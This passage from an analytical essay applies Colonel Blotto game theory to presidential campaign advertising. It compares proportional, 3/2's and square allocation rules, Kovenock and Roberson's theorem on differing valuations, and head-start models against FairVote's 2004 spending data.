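The candidates also don't need to flip a coin if the states are different enough. When Slate gave Bush a 70% chance in Florida and a 30% chance in Ohio, each candidate did best by visiting Ohio, whatever the other did. In that situation, one would expect the two campaigns to behave similarly.

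Paarporn and Marden argue that all that matters is what the other side can foresee. If they are right, campaigns don't have to choose their spending at random. But the model's calculations would still apply only if the two campaigns' plans were unrelated, which is unlikely when both poll the same voters.

Laslier (2000), in *Interpretation of electoral mixed strategies*, suggests that a mixed strategy can describe an ambiguous platform. A party campaigns on a blend of several policies, and each voter identifies it with one of them, with more voters choosing the policies that have more weight in the blend. This makes sense for promises, which voters can understand differently, but it is hard to apply to advertising budgets, because a campaign that blended its possible allocations would spend the average amount in each state. That average is the proportional rule, which a rival can beat if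 it anticipates the campaign's spending.

Finally, a campaign might change its plan every week, so its total would combine several draws. This would help explain why the parties' spending looked alike, since both totals would move toward the average. With five independent weekly draws of equal size over the sixteen states, the share of money that would have to move to make the parties match falls from a third to about 15%, still well above the actual figure. But Florida's share would also move toward its average of 15.6%, and the chance that a party's five-week total for Florida would reach 27% is about one in a thousand.

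## Rules that favour the largest states

In the evenly spread equilibrium, a party's average spending in a state is proportional to the state's electoral votes. Other models give large states more than a proportional share. *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning* (Brams and Davis, 1974) concluded that candidates should spend in proportion to electoral votes raised to the power 3/2. Vié derived a rule that uses the square of electoral votes. In 2004 California had eleven times as many electoral votes as Nevada, so it would get eleven times as much money under the proportional rule, about 36 times under the 3/2's rule and 121 times under the square rule.

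### Where the power 3/2 comes from

Brams and Davis replaced the all-or-nothing winning rule with a model of undecided voters. Suppose the committed voters in a state split evenly, so that its $n$ undecided voters settle the result. One party spends $d$ there and the other spends $r$. Each undecided voter chooses the first party with a probability equal to its share of the spending,

$$p = \frac{d}{d+r},$$

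independently of all the other voters.

If $p$ rises above one half, the first party gains $n(p - \tfrac12)$ votes on average. Its vote also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/2$ votes. The average gain grows in proportion to $n$ but the random variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so a small advantage is more reliable in a large state. When $p$ is very close to one half, the party's chance of carrying the state is approximately

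$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\left(p-\frac12\right).$$

With 100 undecided voters, raising $p$ from 50% to 51% improves the chance of carrying the state by about 8 percentage points. With four times as many voters, the same increase improves the chance by about 16 points, or twice as much.

If both parties are spending $d$ in the state, an extra dollar from one of them raises its $p$ by $1/(4d)$. For a state with $v$ electoral votes, that dollar therefore wins, on average,

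$$v \times \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} \times \frac{1}{4d}$$

electoral votes. A party has no reason to move a dollar if this amount is the same in every state, which requires spending proportional to $v\sqrt{n}$. If the number of undecided voters is proportional to electoral votes, then $\sqrt{n}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v}$, and spending is proportional to $v^{3/2}$.

An exercise in *Electing the President*, a chapter in the study guide to a mathematics textbook, has three toss-up states with 4, 9 and 25 electoral votes. The 3/2's rule divides the money among them in the ratio 8:27:125, which gives the largest state 78%, compared with 66% under the proportional rule.

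The last step of the derivation is approximate because small states have fewer people per electoral vote. Brams and Davis used population to estimate the number of undecided voters and calculated that a voter in the largest states could be up to three times as attractive a target as one in the smallest.

The extra half power comes entirely from the winner taking all of a state's electoral votes. If the parties instead wanted as many individual votes as possible, an extra dollar would win $n/(4d)$ votes on average, with no square root. They would then spend in proportion to each state's undecided voters, rather than its electoral votes as in the earlier proportional rule.

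### Candidate visits and close states

Brams and Davis tested their 3/2's rule on the travels of presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the campaigns from 1960 to 1972, and found that it fit quite well. George Wallace's third-party campaign in 1968 was an exception, because its visits correlated slightly better with the proportional rule (0.87) than with the 3/2's rule (0.84). But Wallace and his running mate skipped nearly a third of the states, so Brams and Davis doubted that the comparison meant much. Some of the other campaigns provide little data. For example, Richard Nixon made only 18 appearances in 1972, compared with 228 in 1960.

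Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, estimated the power from the data, since a good correlation with the 3/2's rule doesn't show that 3/2 is the best power. Bartels (1985), in *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign*, reports that their estimates for the close elections of 1960 and 1968 averaged 1.56, with an average standard error of 0.17. That average is close to 3/2 and well above 1.

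However, the larger states also tended to have closer races, and candidates prefer to visit states with close races. Colantoni and colleagues concluded that this explained much of the apparent support for the 3/2's rule. When they controlled for closeness, a smaller preference for large states remained in 1960 and 1968. They suggested two reasons for it. A small state whose proportional share is less than one visit may get none, and candidates revise their plans during the campaign, which can produce a bias toward large states over the whole campaign even if each plan is proportional.

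Colantoni and colleagues also compared the first five weeks of each campaign with the last three, leaving out states that a candidate did not visit. All but one of the estimated powers were between 0.76 and 1.22, and none of those differed significantly from 1. The exception was Lyndon Johnson in 1964, at 0.39. The results support a proportional rule that candidates apply afresh at each stage, but Colantoni and colleagues called an assumption behind the test tenuous.

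Unvisited states cause a more general problem for these estimates. The method uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Colantoni and colleagues had to replace each zero with a small number. For the Democratic ticket in 1972, the estimated power was 1.72 when they used 0.1 and 1.24 when they used 0.5. In 2004, 23 states had no ads, so a national estimate would depend heavily on the same arbitrary choice.

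Brams and Davis replied that their model already accounts for closeness. If undecided voters choose independently, their random choices are more likely to balance out in a large state, so its percentage margin should be smaller. They also saw their rule's simplicity as an advantage. In their *Rejoinder to 'Comment' by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis* (1975), Colantoni and colleagues agreed that margins tended to be smaller in larger states. But they pointed out that the model also predicts the size of the margins, and that this prediction needs testing too.

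That prediction failed badly in Florida in 2004. Bush won the state by 380,978 votes, or about 5%, according to FairVote, so roughly 7.6 million people voted. Even if all of them had been undecided, the model's margin with equal spending would have had a standard deviation of only about 2,800 votes. The Democratic side spent more there and lost, which makes the result harder to explain.

The 3/2's rule assumes that voters decide independently, which is far from true. A debate or a bad economic report can move many voters in the same direction, so a large state's result can be just as uncertain, in percentage terms, as a small one's. If such shared shifts cause most of the uncertainty, the factor $\sqrt{n}$ disappears from the calculation, and spending should be proportional to electoral votes.

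Still, some campaigns have spent roughly as the rule recommends. Bartels used state-by-state records from Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign and estimated a power of 1.70 for radio and television advertising and 1.64 for campaign trips, but only 1.20 for money given to state organizations and 1.13 for staff. Controlling for closeness and other differences between the states lowered the power to 1.45 for advertising and 1.30 for trips. Bartels argued that campaigns use advertising and visits to win votes, but spread staff and local money more widely to keep supporters happy.

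Carter advertised in every state. California received the most, about 13% of the money in Bartels's table, and Texas received 7%. In the last weeks of the 2004 campaign, the two states together received $127.

### Giving up a state to beat the rule

Brams and Davis acknowledged that if one party follows their 3/2's rule, the other may gain by moving a lot of money away from the rule's allocation, though not by moving a little.

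In the example with states of 5, 4 and 3 electoral votes and budgets of $12 million, a campaign that follows the 3/2's rule spends about $5.5 million in the largest state, $3.9 million in the middle one and $2.6 million in the smallest. A rival can give up the smallest state and spend $7 million in the largest and $5 million in the middle one, which gives it about 56% of the spending in each. With even 1,000 undecided voters in each of those two states, the rival is almost certain to carry both and win 9 of the 12 electoral votes.

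Real states have many more undecided voters, which makes the problem worse. With a million of them, a party that outspent its rival by 0.4% would win the state about 98% of the time. Because the party that spends slightly more almost always wins, a predictable plan fails for the same reason as in the ordinary Blotto game.

The *Electing the President* chapter of the textbook's instructor's manual warns that conceding a state is also risky, because an opponent who learns of it early can take advantage. It adds that the proportional rule is safe when the parties compete for the popular vote, since if one party follows the rule, the other can do no better than to follow it too. The rule does not give this protection when the parties compete for states.

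Valles and Beaglehole (2024) used a program to study the problem, with two simulated parties playing each other up to 100,000 times. At first, each party gives every possible allocation the same weight. After each round, it reduces each allocation's weight according to how badly it would have done against the rival's latest choice. It then picks its next allocation at random, with higher-weighted allocations more likely to be picked. Averaged over many rounds, the two parties' play approaches an equilibrium.

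With 20 states and 30 units of money, a party has about 19 trillion possible allocations, too many to keep a separate weight for each. Because a party's losses are the sum of its losses in each state, the program can instead keep a running total for each amount the party could spend in each state. In a test of this size with the all-or-nothing winning rule, the program reached an approximate equilibrium in about 18 seconds.

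Valles and Beaglehole then used a winning rule based on undecided voters, much like Brams and Davis's. With state values drawn at random between 1 and 100, average spending was closer to the proportional rule (a distance of 0.50) than to the 3/2's rule (0.83). The proportional rule remained closer even when the program started with a history of 5,000 rounds played by the 3/2's rule.

In another test the values were 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. According to the paper, the 3/2's rule came closer this time, but the reported distances are 3.35 from the 3/2's rule and 0.96 from the proportional rule, which would make the proportional rule closer. The two distances may have been swapped. The discrepancy matters because this test may be more relevant to the Electoral College than the first one, since electoral votes are also very unequal.

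When one party followed the 3/2's rule and did not adapt, its rival did best by nearly abandoning a state of moderate value and concentrating on more valuable ones. Valles and Beaglehole found something similar when they replaced the rule with real campaign visits:

- In 2008 the Republican ticket made 114 visits to nine battleground states and the Democratic ticket made 98. The best Democratic response to the Republican visits concentrated on four states, including three of the four largest, and almost ignored the other five.
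- In 2020 the Republicans made 61 visits to eight states and the Democrats made 45. The best Democratic response exceeded the Republican visits in five states and almost abandoned the other three. The Republicans had enough visits to beat the Democrats' actual plan in all eight.

These responses show that the real plans were exploitable in the model, but not that the campaigns made mistakes. Neither campaign could know all of its opponent's visits in advance, and an opponent that noticed a state being abandoned could move its own visits elsewhere.

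Giving up states in this way can't explain why California had no ads in 2004. The strategy works because the rival wastes money in the state that the party gives up, but neither party spent anything in California. If the model had been right about California, either party could have won its 55 electoral votes with a very small advertising purchase.

### Vié's square rule

Vié's rule comes from a game in which each party has its own value for every state and doesn't know the other party's values. Each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two parties' values are independent. The winning rule is all-or-nothing, and both parties have the same budget.

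Suppose each party spends $s(v)$ in a state it values at $v$, where $s$ is the same for both parties and increases with $v$. If a party values a state at $v$ but spends $s(u)$, the amount for a state worth $u$, it wins when its rival values the state at less than $u$. This has probability $u$, so the party's average gain is $uv$. A small increase in $u$ raises this gain at rate $v$ and the party's spending at rate $s'(u)$.

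In equilibrium the party chooses $u = v$, and its last dollar must bring the same gain in every state. This means $v/s'(v)$ is constant, so $s'(v)$ is proportional to $v$. Integrating from zero gives spending proportional to $v^2$. The half of the states that the party values most receives seven-eighths of its money.

The argument fails if the values are electoral votes, which are publicly known and the same for both parties. Florida, for example, had 27 in 2004. In Vié's game, a party that values a state highly can expect that its rival probably values it less, but with electoral votes it knows that the rival values the state equally. If both parties followed the square rule, they would tie in every state, and either could do better by giving up a small one. In Vié's own simulations with common values, another plan beat the square rule.

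Even with private values, the square rule depends on every value being equally likely. But most states have few electoral votes, and only New York and Texas fall between Florida (27) and California (55). In Vié's general formula, a party raises its spending to outbid rivals with slightly lower values, so it has little reason to spend more where there is a gap in the list of values. If each party drew its private values from the actual list of electoral votes, it would spend only about 1.3 times as much on a state worth 55 as on one worth 27, compared with about four times under the square rule.

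The resemblance Vié sees between the square rule and the 2004 advertising pattern is therefore weak evidence for the model. The square may still be a useful description of the data even if the theory behind it does not apply, so it is worth comparing with the other powers.

### The three powers and the 2004 figures

The first comparison covers all 51 contests. The table shows the percentage of money each rule would give to the seven largest states, alongside their actual shares from FairVote's data.

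| State | Electoral votes | Proportional rule | 3/2's rule | Square rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 55 | 10% | 19% | 29% | 0% |
| Texas | 34 | 6% | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| New York | 31 | 6% | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Florida | 27 | 5% | 6% | 7% | 27% |
| Illinois | 21 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Pennsylvania | 21 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| Ohio | 20 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 20% |

Raising electoral votes to a higher power barely improves the prediction for Florida and makes the predictions for the neglected states much worse. California, Texas, New York and Illinois would together receive 26% of the money under the proportional rule, 40% under the 3/2's rule and 54% under the square rule. To match the actual pattern, 70% of the money would have to move to a different state under the proportional rule, 71% under the 3/2's rule and 75% under the square rule.

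The results look better if the rules apply only to the sixteen states that received more than $1 million.

| State | Electoral votes | Proportional rule | 3/2's rule | Square rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 27 | 16% | 22% | 28% | 27% |
| Pennsylvania | 21 | 12% | 15% | 17% | 16% |
| Ohio | 20 | 12% | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| Michigan | 17 | 10% | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| Missouri | 11 | 6% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
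| Wisconsin | 10 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Nevada | 5 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 4% |

The square rule predicts Florida's and Pennsylvania's shares almost exactly, but it gives Michigan nearly twice its actual share and Nevada only about a quarter of its. Across the sixteen states, 26% of the money allocated by the proportional rule would have to move to match actual spending, compared with 19% for the 3/2's rule and 17% for the square rule.

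The square rule does only slightly better, and that result depends on which states are included. With only the eleven states that received the most money, the figures are 16%, 12% and 14%, so the 3/2's rule does best. Florida's share under the square rule rises to 32%, while its actual share of the money spent in those states was 29%.

For the sixteen states, estimating the power directly with Colantoni and colleagues' method gives 1.3, with a standard error of 0.4. This is compatible with both the proportional rule (a power of 1) and the 3/2's rule (1.5), and it does not clearly exclude the square (2), so it doesn't settle the matter either.

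No single power of electoral votes fits spending in the contested states well. Florida had 1.6 times as many electoral votes as Michigan but received 4.8 times as much money, which would require a power of about 3.4. Michigan had 3.4 times as many electoral votes as Nevada but received 1.6 times as much money, which would require about 0.4.

A more complicated formula based only on electoral votes wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still treat states with the same number of votes alike, and those states received very different amounts. Pennsylvania and Illinois both had 21 electoral votes, but Pennsylvania received $36.8 million and Illinois received nothing. Amounts also differed among the states that the campaigns contested. Iowa and Oregon had seven electoral votes each, but Iowa received $9.4 million and Oregon $2.3 million.

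If a formula never gives a larger state less than a smaller one, even the version that best fits the 2004 figures would put more than half of the money in the wrong states. Electoral votes can help to explain why Florida received more than Nevada once both were in contention, but the choice of which states to contest must depend on something else.

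## When the two parties value the same state differently

Electoral votes alone can't explain why both sides spent heavily in Florida and nothing in California. Vié suggests that a state can be worth different amounts to the two parties, and proposes calculating its value to each party by multiplying its electoral votes by that party's chance of winning it. If the Democrats had a 95% chance of carrying California in 2004, its 55 votes were worth about 52 to them and about 3 to the Republicans. Florida, with 27 votes and an even race, was worth 13.5 to each side.

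California is worth more than Florida in total, but the theory of Blotto games with differing valuations predicts that California will attract much less money, because the party that values a state less limits what both parties spend there.

### How the lower valuation limits spending

Kovenock and Roberson treat each state as an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays its bid. Advertising is similar because a campaign that loses a state doesn't get its money back.

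Unspent money is worth nothing to a campaign, so spending in one state makes sense only if the same money wouldn't win more elsewhere. Suppose that, for both parties, an extra $1 million spent elsewhere wins one electoral vote on average. The Republicans have no reason to spend more than $3 million in California, which they value at only 3 votes. The Democrats value it at 52, but they don't need to spend more than $3 million either, because the Republicans won't.

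Within that range, both parties still have to be unpredictable. If the Democrats are equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $3 million, each million the Republicans spend raises their chance of winning the state by a third. A third of 3 votes is one vote, which is what they could win by spending that million elsewhere, so the Republicans can't gain by spending more or less.

The Democrats value California at 52, so an extra million is worth spending if it raises their chance of winning by just 1/52. From zero to $3 million, these increases add up to 3/52, or about 6%. The Republicans must spend nothing in California the other 94% of the time, or the Democrats could do better by choosing a particular amount.

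On average, the Democrats spend $1.5 million in California and the Republicans about $87,000. In Florida, which both parties value at 13.5, each is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $13.5 million, averaging $6.75 million. Florida therefore gets more than eight times as much money as California, though it has half as many electoral votes.

If the Democrats cared even more about California, they would not spend more there, as long as the value of money elsewhere stayed the same. Instead, the Republicans would give up on the state more often.

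### The theorem

Kovenock and Roberson prove their main result for the *General Lotto game*, which has the same rules as the Blotto game except that a party's spending has to match its budget only on average. A party can overspend in one draw if it underspends in another.

Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be a state's value to the two parties, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be what an extra dollar is worth to each of them. Compare $v_A/\lambda_A$ with $v_B/\lambda_B$, and call the higher figure $H$ and the lower one $L$. In equilibrium:

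- The party with the higher figure is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $L$, so it spends $L/2$ on average.
- The other party spends nothing with probability $1 - L/H$. Otherwise it is also equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $L$. Its average is $L^2/2H$.

Each party's averages must add up to its budget, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. Kovenock and Roberson prove that the equations always have at least one solution, that every solution gives an equilibrium, and that no other kind of equilibrium exists. With common values there is only one solution, and if the budgets are also equal, it gives the evenly spread equilibrium from the basic model.

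The theorem says that if there are at least three states, each with some value to both parties, and each party has a budget above zero, both parties spend something on average in every state. It can therefore explain low spending in California, but not a policy of never spending there. In the example, the Republicans usually spend nothing there, while the Democrats almost always spend something.

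A real campaign has to keep within its budget every time, so the Lotto solution carries over only if a party can link its spending across states, as in the basic Blotto game. Kovenock and Roberson show that this is possible if every state belongs to a group of at least $2H/L$ states with the same pair of values. A group of two is enough for toss-ups like Florida, but California would need a group of 35. California doesn't meet the condition because it was the only state with 55 electoral votes. The Lotto solution could still carry over, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

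The Lotto solution definitely fails if it sometimes requires a party to spend more than its budget in one state. Suppose the only states are California, Florida and an imaginary Republican state that mirrors California. In the Lotto solution, each party has a budget of $8.3 million and spends 81% of it in Florida on average. But the amounts for Florida range up to $13.5 million, which neither party can afford. Florida would still be the main battleground, but the exact distributions would have to be different.

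With all 51 contests, no single state would require that much. Even so, Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, describe it as an open question whether an exact equilibrium exists when the parties' values differ. As a practical substitute, they suggest that each party draw an amount for every state separately from the Lotto distributions, then scale all the amounts so that they add up to its budget.

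Vu and colleagues prove that neither party can gain much by abandoning this plan if there are many battlefields. The possible gain, as a share of the total value, shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of battlefields. It can be larger when values or budgets are very unequal. Under Vié's valuations, a state could be worth as much as 52 for the Democrats in California and as little as 0.15 for a party with a 5% chance in a three-vote state, so 51 contests may be too few for a good approximation.

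### Different equilibria, different battlegrounds

When the parties value states differently, the game can have several equilibria, and the money may go to different states in each. Kovenock and Roberson give an example with equal budgets. The parties agree on the value of some states, which make up 10% of the total. The rest fall into two equal groups. One party values the states in the first group nine times as much as its rival does, and the reverse is true in the second.

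This game has five equilibria. In the symmetric one, each party spends half of its money in the states both parties value equally, even though those states account for only a tenth of the value. This resembles the campaigns' concentration on Florida. Each party wins 82% of what it values, because it usually wins the states it cares about more.

In one of the least symmetric equilibria, the states that both parties value equally receive 10% of the money. About 82% goes to the states that the second party values more, where the first party spends two-thirds of its budget and the second party spends 97%. That leaves the second party almost nothing for the other states, so it wins 54% of what it values, while the first party wins 93%.

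The extra equilibria remain when the numbers change slightly. Predicting that money will go to the states that both parties value therefore requires an assumption about which equilibrium the campaigns reach. The symmetric equilibrium is a natural choice when the parties are similar, but the theorem doesn't show that the campaigns will reach it.

### What the theorem predicts for 2004

Vié's valuations lead to a simple formula when an extra dollar is worth the same to both parties. In a state with $v$ electoral votes where the favorite has a chance $p$ of winning, the two parties' combined spending is on average proportional to

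$$v \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The fraction is the underdog's odds of winning. It equals 1 in a toss-up, one-third if the favorite has a 75% chance, and 1/19 if the favorite has a 95% chance. Spending per electoral vote is highest in toss-ups and falls quickly as one party pulls ahead.

As a rough test, suppose that the two parties had equal budgets, that the sixteen states that received more than $1 million in the last weeks of the 2004 campaign were toss-ups, and that the party that won each of the other states had a 95% chance of winning it. The equations then have only one solution, and an extra dollar is worth nearly the same to both parties because their safe states had similar numbers of electoral votes (168 for the Democrats and 197 for the Republicans).

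The sixteen states would receive 90% of the money, compared with more than 98% in reality. California would receive 1.5%, or about $3.6 million, instead of 10% under the proportional rule. About 30% of the money would have to move to a different state to match actual spending, compared with 70% under the proportional rule.

This is a large improvement, but almost all of it comes from choosing which states to call toss-ups, and that choice was based on where the money went. Within the sixteen toss-ups, each state's valuation is half its electoral votes, so the predictions follow the proportional rule. Florida would receive 14% of the money, about half of its actual share. Raising the favorites' chances in the other states to 99% would bring the sixteen states' total close to its actual level, but Florida would still get only 15%.

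This explanation accounts for Florida's share only if the other contested states were less evenly balanced than Florida. But according to FairVote, Florida was only the twelfth-closest state in 2004, although it had been the closest in 2000. Wisconsin and Iowa were closer in 2004 and received much less money per electoral vote. Final margins can differ from what the campaigns expected, so these results don't refute the explanation, but they don't support the idea that Florida was unusually even.

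### Vié's genetic algorithm

Vié searched for good strategies with a *genetic algorithm*, a method modeled on biological evolution. It works as follows:

1. The program creates a set of random plans for dividing each party's budget.
2. It plays them against the rival's plans. A plan does well if it outscores its rivals.
3. It combines parts of the most successful plans to make new ones.
4. It changes some of the new plans at random, so that the search isn't limited to combinations of the original plans.
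5. It repeats the process with the new plans.

Vié used ten battlefields, 50 strategies and 1,000 rounds, and interprets the process as social learning, in which players copy and recombine strategies that have worked for others.

When Vié gave the two parties different random values for the battlefields, both learned to put most of their money into the ones they both valued highly. Their allocations ended up almost identical, with a correlation of 0.992. The two sides' actual spending in 2004 had a similar correlation, about 0.99 across all 51 contests, mainly because both spent so much in Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

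But Kovenock and Roberson's theorem predicts a lower correlation. If the parties' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their average spending has a correlation of about 0.85 in the symmetric equilibrium with many battlefields. The parties' spending differs because the one that values a battlefield more spends more on it. With only ten battlefields, the correlation could be higher by chance, but the way Vié's algorithm rewards plans suggests another reason.

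In the theorem, a party maximizes the value it wins, regardless of how well its rival does. In Vié's algorithm, a plan succeeds by outscoring the rival's plan, so taking value away from the rival is as useful as winning it. If each party's score uses its own valuations, winning a battlefield instead of losing it changes the gap between the scores by the sum of the two valuations. This sum is the same for both parties, so they are in effect competing for prizes with common values. It is therefore unsurprising that they learn to spend alike.

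This causes a problem for Vié's explanation of 2004. If a state's value to each party is its electoral votes multiplied by the party's chance of winning, the two values always add up to the state's electoral votes, which are 55 for California (52 + 3) and 27 for Florida (13.5 + 13.5). Parties trying to outscore each other would treat California as about twice as important as Florida, however safe it was. The prediction that California gets little money depends on each party caring only about its own score, as in the theorem.

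The learned plans also may not be equilibria. In a game that treats both parties alike, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. Another plan beat the square rule in Vié's simulations, so the square rule isn't an equilibrium of the finite game.

The same standard applies to the learned plan. A varied set of 50 plans could serve as a mixed strategy, but if they have all become similar, the party is predictable and a rival can beat it. The search also tried at most 50,000 plans for each party, while there are about four trillion ways to divide a budget among ten battlefields in units of one percent. A search can find a good plan without trying them all, but when it stops improving, it may still have missed a better reply.

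Later research has developed methods better suited to mixed strategies. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) trains neural networks whose output varies at random, so that a single network can represent a mixed strategy. Its test problems include Blotto games in which players have different budgets, battlefields differ in value, and players value the same battlefield differently. These games are general benchmarks and don't use valuations from a real campaign.

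### Does the poorer side concentrate its money?

Vié also simulated parties with unequal budgets. The poorer party generally learned to concentrate its money on fewer battlefields, although the pattern reversed when its budget was 85% of its rival's. Vié compares this concentration to guerrilla warfare and cites an experiment by Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta in which players with fewer resources behaved similarly, leaving some battlefields with nothing.

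The theoretical reason is that a party with less money than its rival can't compete everywhere, but it can still win some battlefields if its rival doesn't know which ones it will choose. Kovenock and Roberson explain that when all battlefields have the same value, and that value is the same for both parties, the poorer party focuses on fewer and fewer battlefields, chosen at random, as its budget shrinks relative to its rival's.

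With $n$ battlefields, the poorer party can't usefully narrow its focus any further once its budget falls to $2/n$ of its rival's, which is about 13% with sixteen states. The Republican side had 78% as much money as the Democratic side in the last weeks of the 2004 campaign, so this limit didn't apply.

Exact solutions are still incomplete when budgets come in whole units. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, solves the game when the weaker side has few enough or many enough units. With ten battlefields and 100 units for the stronger side, for example, the formulas cover a weaker side with at most 10 units or at least 18. They would cover a budget of 78 units, but only if the states were equal in value.

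The Lotto solution with common values predicts that the Republican side would, on average, spend nothing in three or four of the sixteen states contested in 2004. The Republican side actually spent money in all sixteen, though only $148,134 in Washington.

The Republicans didn't concentrate their money more overall, either. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the states' shares of spending. The reciprocal of this sum is the number of equally funded states that would produce the same concentration. FairVote's figures give 6.6 states for the Democratic side and 6.4 for the Republican side. After correcting the probable copying error in Ohio and the mistaken total in Missouri, the result is 6.5 for both.

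According to the theorem, the sum of squares should have been about 28% higher on average for the Republicans. A single election can differ a lot from the average, so the equal concentration isn't strong evidence against the theory. Vié's simulations don't give a clear prediction for this case, because the 2004 budgets were close to the ratio at which the pattern reversed. The Republican side had 78% as much money as the Democratic side, or 89% if only Bush's and Kerry's own ads count.

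This kind of concentration doesn't explain why Florida received so much advertising. In the theory and the experiment, the poorer side concentrates its spending on battlefields that its rival can't predict. In 2004 both sides concentrated on the same states, and newspapers had published lists of them.

### The problem of inferring valuations

Vié's simulations used random values, so they show how parties might behave if both valued some battlefields highly. They do not show that Florida was such a battlefield in 2004 or that California wasn't, because that would require knowing how the parties valued actual states.

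Vié raises the possibility of inferring the parties' valuations from their spending, which economists call *revealed preference*. But if heavy spending in Florida is the only evidence that the parties valued it highly, it would be circular to explain the spending by that valuation.

The circularity is especially serious here because the theorem can fit almost any spending pattern. Suppose one party spends an average of $a$ in a state and the other spends a smaller amount $b$. If a dollar is worth the same to both parties, valuations of

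$$\frac{2a^2}{b} \quad\text{and}\quad 2a$$

reproduce these amounts exactly. For California in the earlier example, average spending of $1.5 million and $87,000 gives back the valuations of 52 and 3. There are two amounts per state and two valuations to choose, so as long as both amounts are above zero, the theory can't fail. It would have fit equally well if the parties had spent most of their money in California and ignored Florida.

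Vié's formula is more restrictive, and therefore easier to test, because the two parties' valuations of a state must add up to its electoral votes. Under the theorem, how lopsided a state was can be inferred from the total spending there, and so can how the parties should have divided that spending. If Florida was a toss-up, a state that received a third as much money per electoral vote must have had a favorite with a 75% chance of winning, and the favorite should have outspent the underdog there by three to one on average.

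The next table makes this comparison for seven of the contested states, using FairVote's data. The favorite is the party that won the state. To adjust for the difference in budgets, the last column divides the share of its budget that the favorite's side spent in the state by the share that the underdog's side spent there. This column uses the corrected Missouri figure.

| State | Spending per electoral vote, relative to Florida | Predicted ratio of favorite's spending to underdog's | Actual ratio |
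|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 33% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Colorado | 33% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Maine | 23% | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| West Virginia | 19% | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Oregon | 14% | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Missouri | 9% | 11 | 1.8 |
| Washington | 5% | 22 | 5.5 |

In every state, the actual ratio was much lower than predicted. In West Virginia and Oregon, the underdog even spent a larger share of its budget than the favorite did. Only Washington was close to the pattern of a favorite defending a state that its opponent had largely given up.

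The predictions are averages, so a single state could easily differ from them. But under the theorem, the underdog should usually have spent nothing in each of these seven states, with a probability of two-thirds in Michigan and about nine-tenths in Missouri. In 2004 the underdog advertised in all seven. If the campaigns changed their plans weekly, the mismatch would be even harder to explain as chance.

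A simpler interpretation is that both parties put a similar, low value on an extra dollar of advertising in these states. The theorem is compatible with that only if we drop Vié's formula and give the parties nearly equal valuations. Differences between the parties would then explain little of the spending pattern. Most of it would come from common valuations that don't match electoral votes, and those would need a separate explanation.

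A researcher could avoid the circularity by estimating each party's chances from polls or betting odds published before the spending, calculating the valuations from those estimates, and comparing the theorem's predictions with each side's spending. Vié did not do this. The estimates would ideally come from before the campaign, because polls taken during it could reflect earlier advertising.

Multiplying electoral votes by the chance of winning has a more basic problem that better data would not solve. In a Blotto game, spending determines who wins, so the chance of winning should be a result of the game and not part of the prize. In the rough model of 2004 above, the Democrats never spend more than about 6% of their budget in California. The Republicans could therefore win it for certain by spending slightly more than that, while winning Florida for certain would cost them 28% of their budget.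 They pass up California only because they value it at about 3 votes, even though winning it would give them all 55.

The low valuation is a substitute for the difficulty of winning California, which Republicans could not have won by slightly outspending the Democrats. *Blotto Politics* represents this difficulty directly by giving one party a head start in the state and leaving the state's electoral votes at their full value.

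## Party leanings as head starts

California's 55 electoral votes are worth the same to both parties, but the parties would have to spend different amounts to win them. In *Blotto Politics* (2013), Alan Washburn of the Naval Postgraduate School represents this difference as a *head start*, the lead, in dollars, that a party holds in a state before either side spends money there. If the Democrats have a head start of $20 million in California, the Republicans must outspend them there by more than $20 million to win.

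Actual results are hard to explain without head starts of this kind. In 2000 Bush and the RNC spent $11.5 million on television in California and Gore spent nothing, but Gore won the state easily. In 2004, according to FairVote's figures, the side that spent more lost seven of the sixteen states that received more than $1 million in spending. Only Democrats advertised in Alabama, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee, and Bush won all four.

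Such results give only a minimum size for a head start. Gore's lead in California was worth more than $11.5 million, but it could have been $15 million or $150 million. In a close state like New Hampshire, where the Republican side spent more, Kerry may have won by chance.

### When a lead costs too much to overcome

Paarporn and Marden call head starts "favoritism" and mention parties' structural advantages in certain states. Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, call them "pre-allocations" and use California's pro-Democratic voters as an example. They begin with an all-pay auction for a single prize and work out how much each side spends, whatever the size of the head start.

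Suppose again that $1 million spent elsewhere wins one electoral vote on average. California, with 55 electoral votes, is then worth $55 million to each party. If the Democrats have a head start of $60 million there, the Republicans would need to spend more than $60 million to win the state, and that money would win more than 60 votes elsewhere. So the Republicans spend nothing in California, and neither do the Democrats, because they are already ahead.

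If the Democrats have a head start of $40 million in California, the state is sometimes worth contesting. In equilibrium, each party spends nothing there 73% of the time. Otherwise the Democrats spend up to $15 million and the Republicans spend between $40 million and $55 million, with every amount in each party's range equally likely. The Republicans can't improve on this, because any amount in their range wins as many votes on average in California as it would elsewhere. For example, spending $50 million gives them a 91% chance of winning California's 55 votes, which is 50 votes on average.

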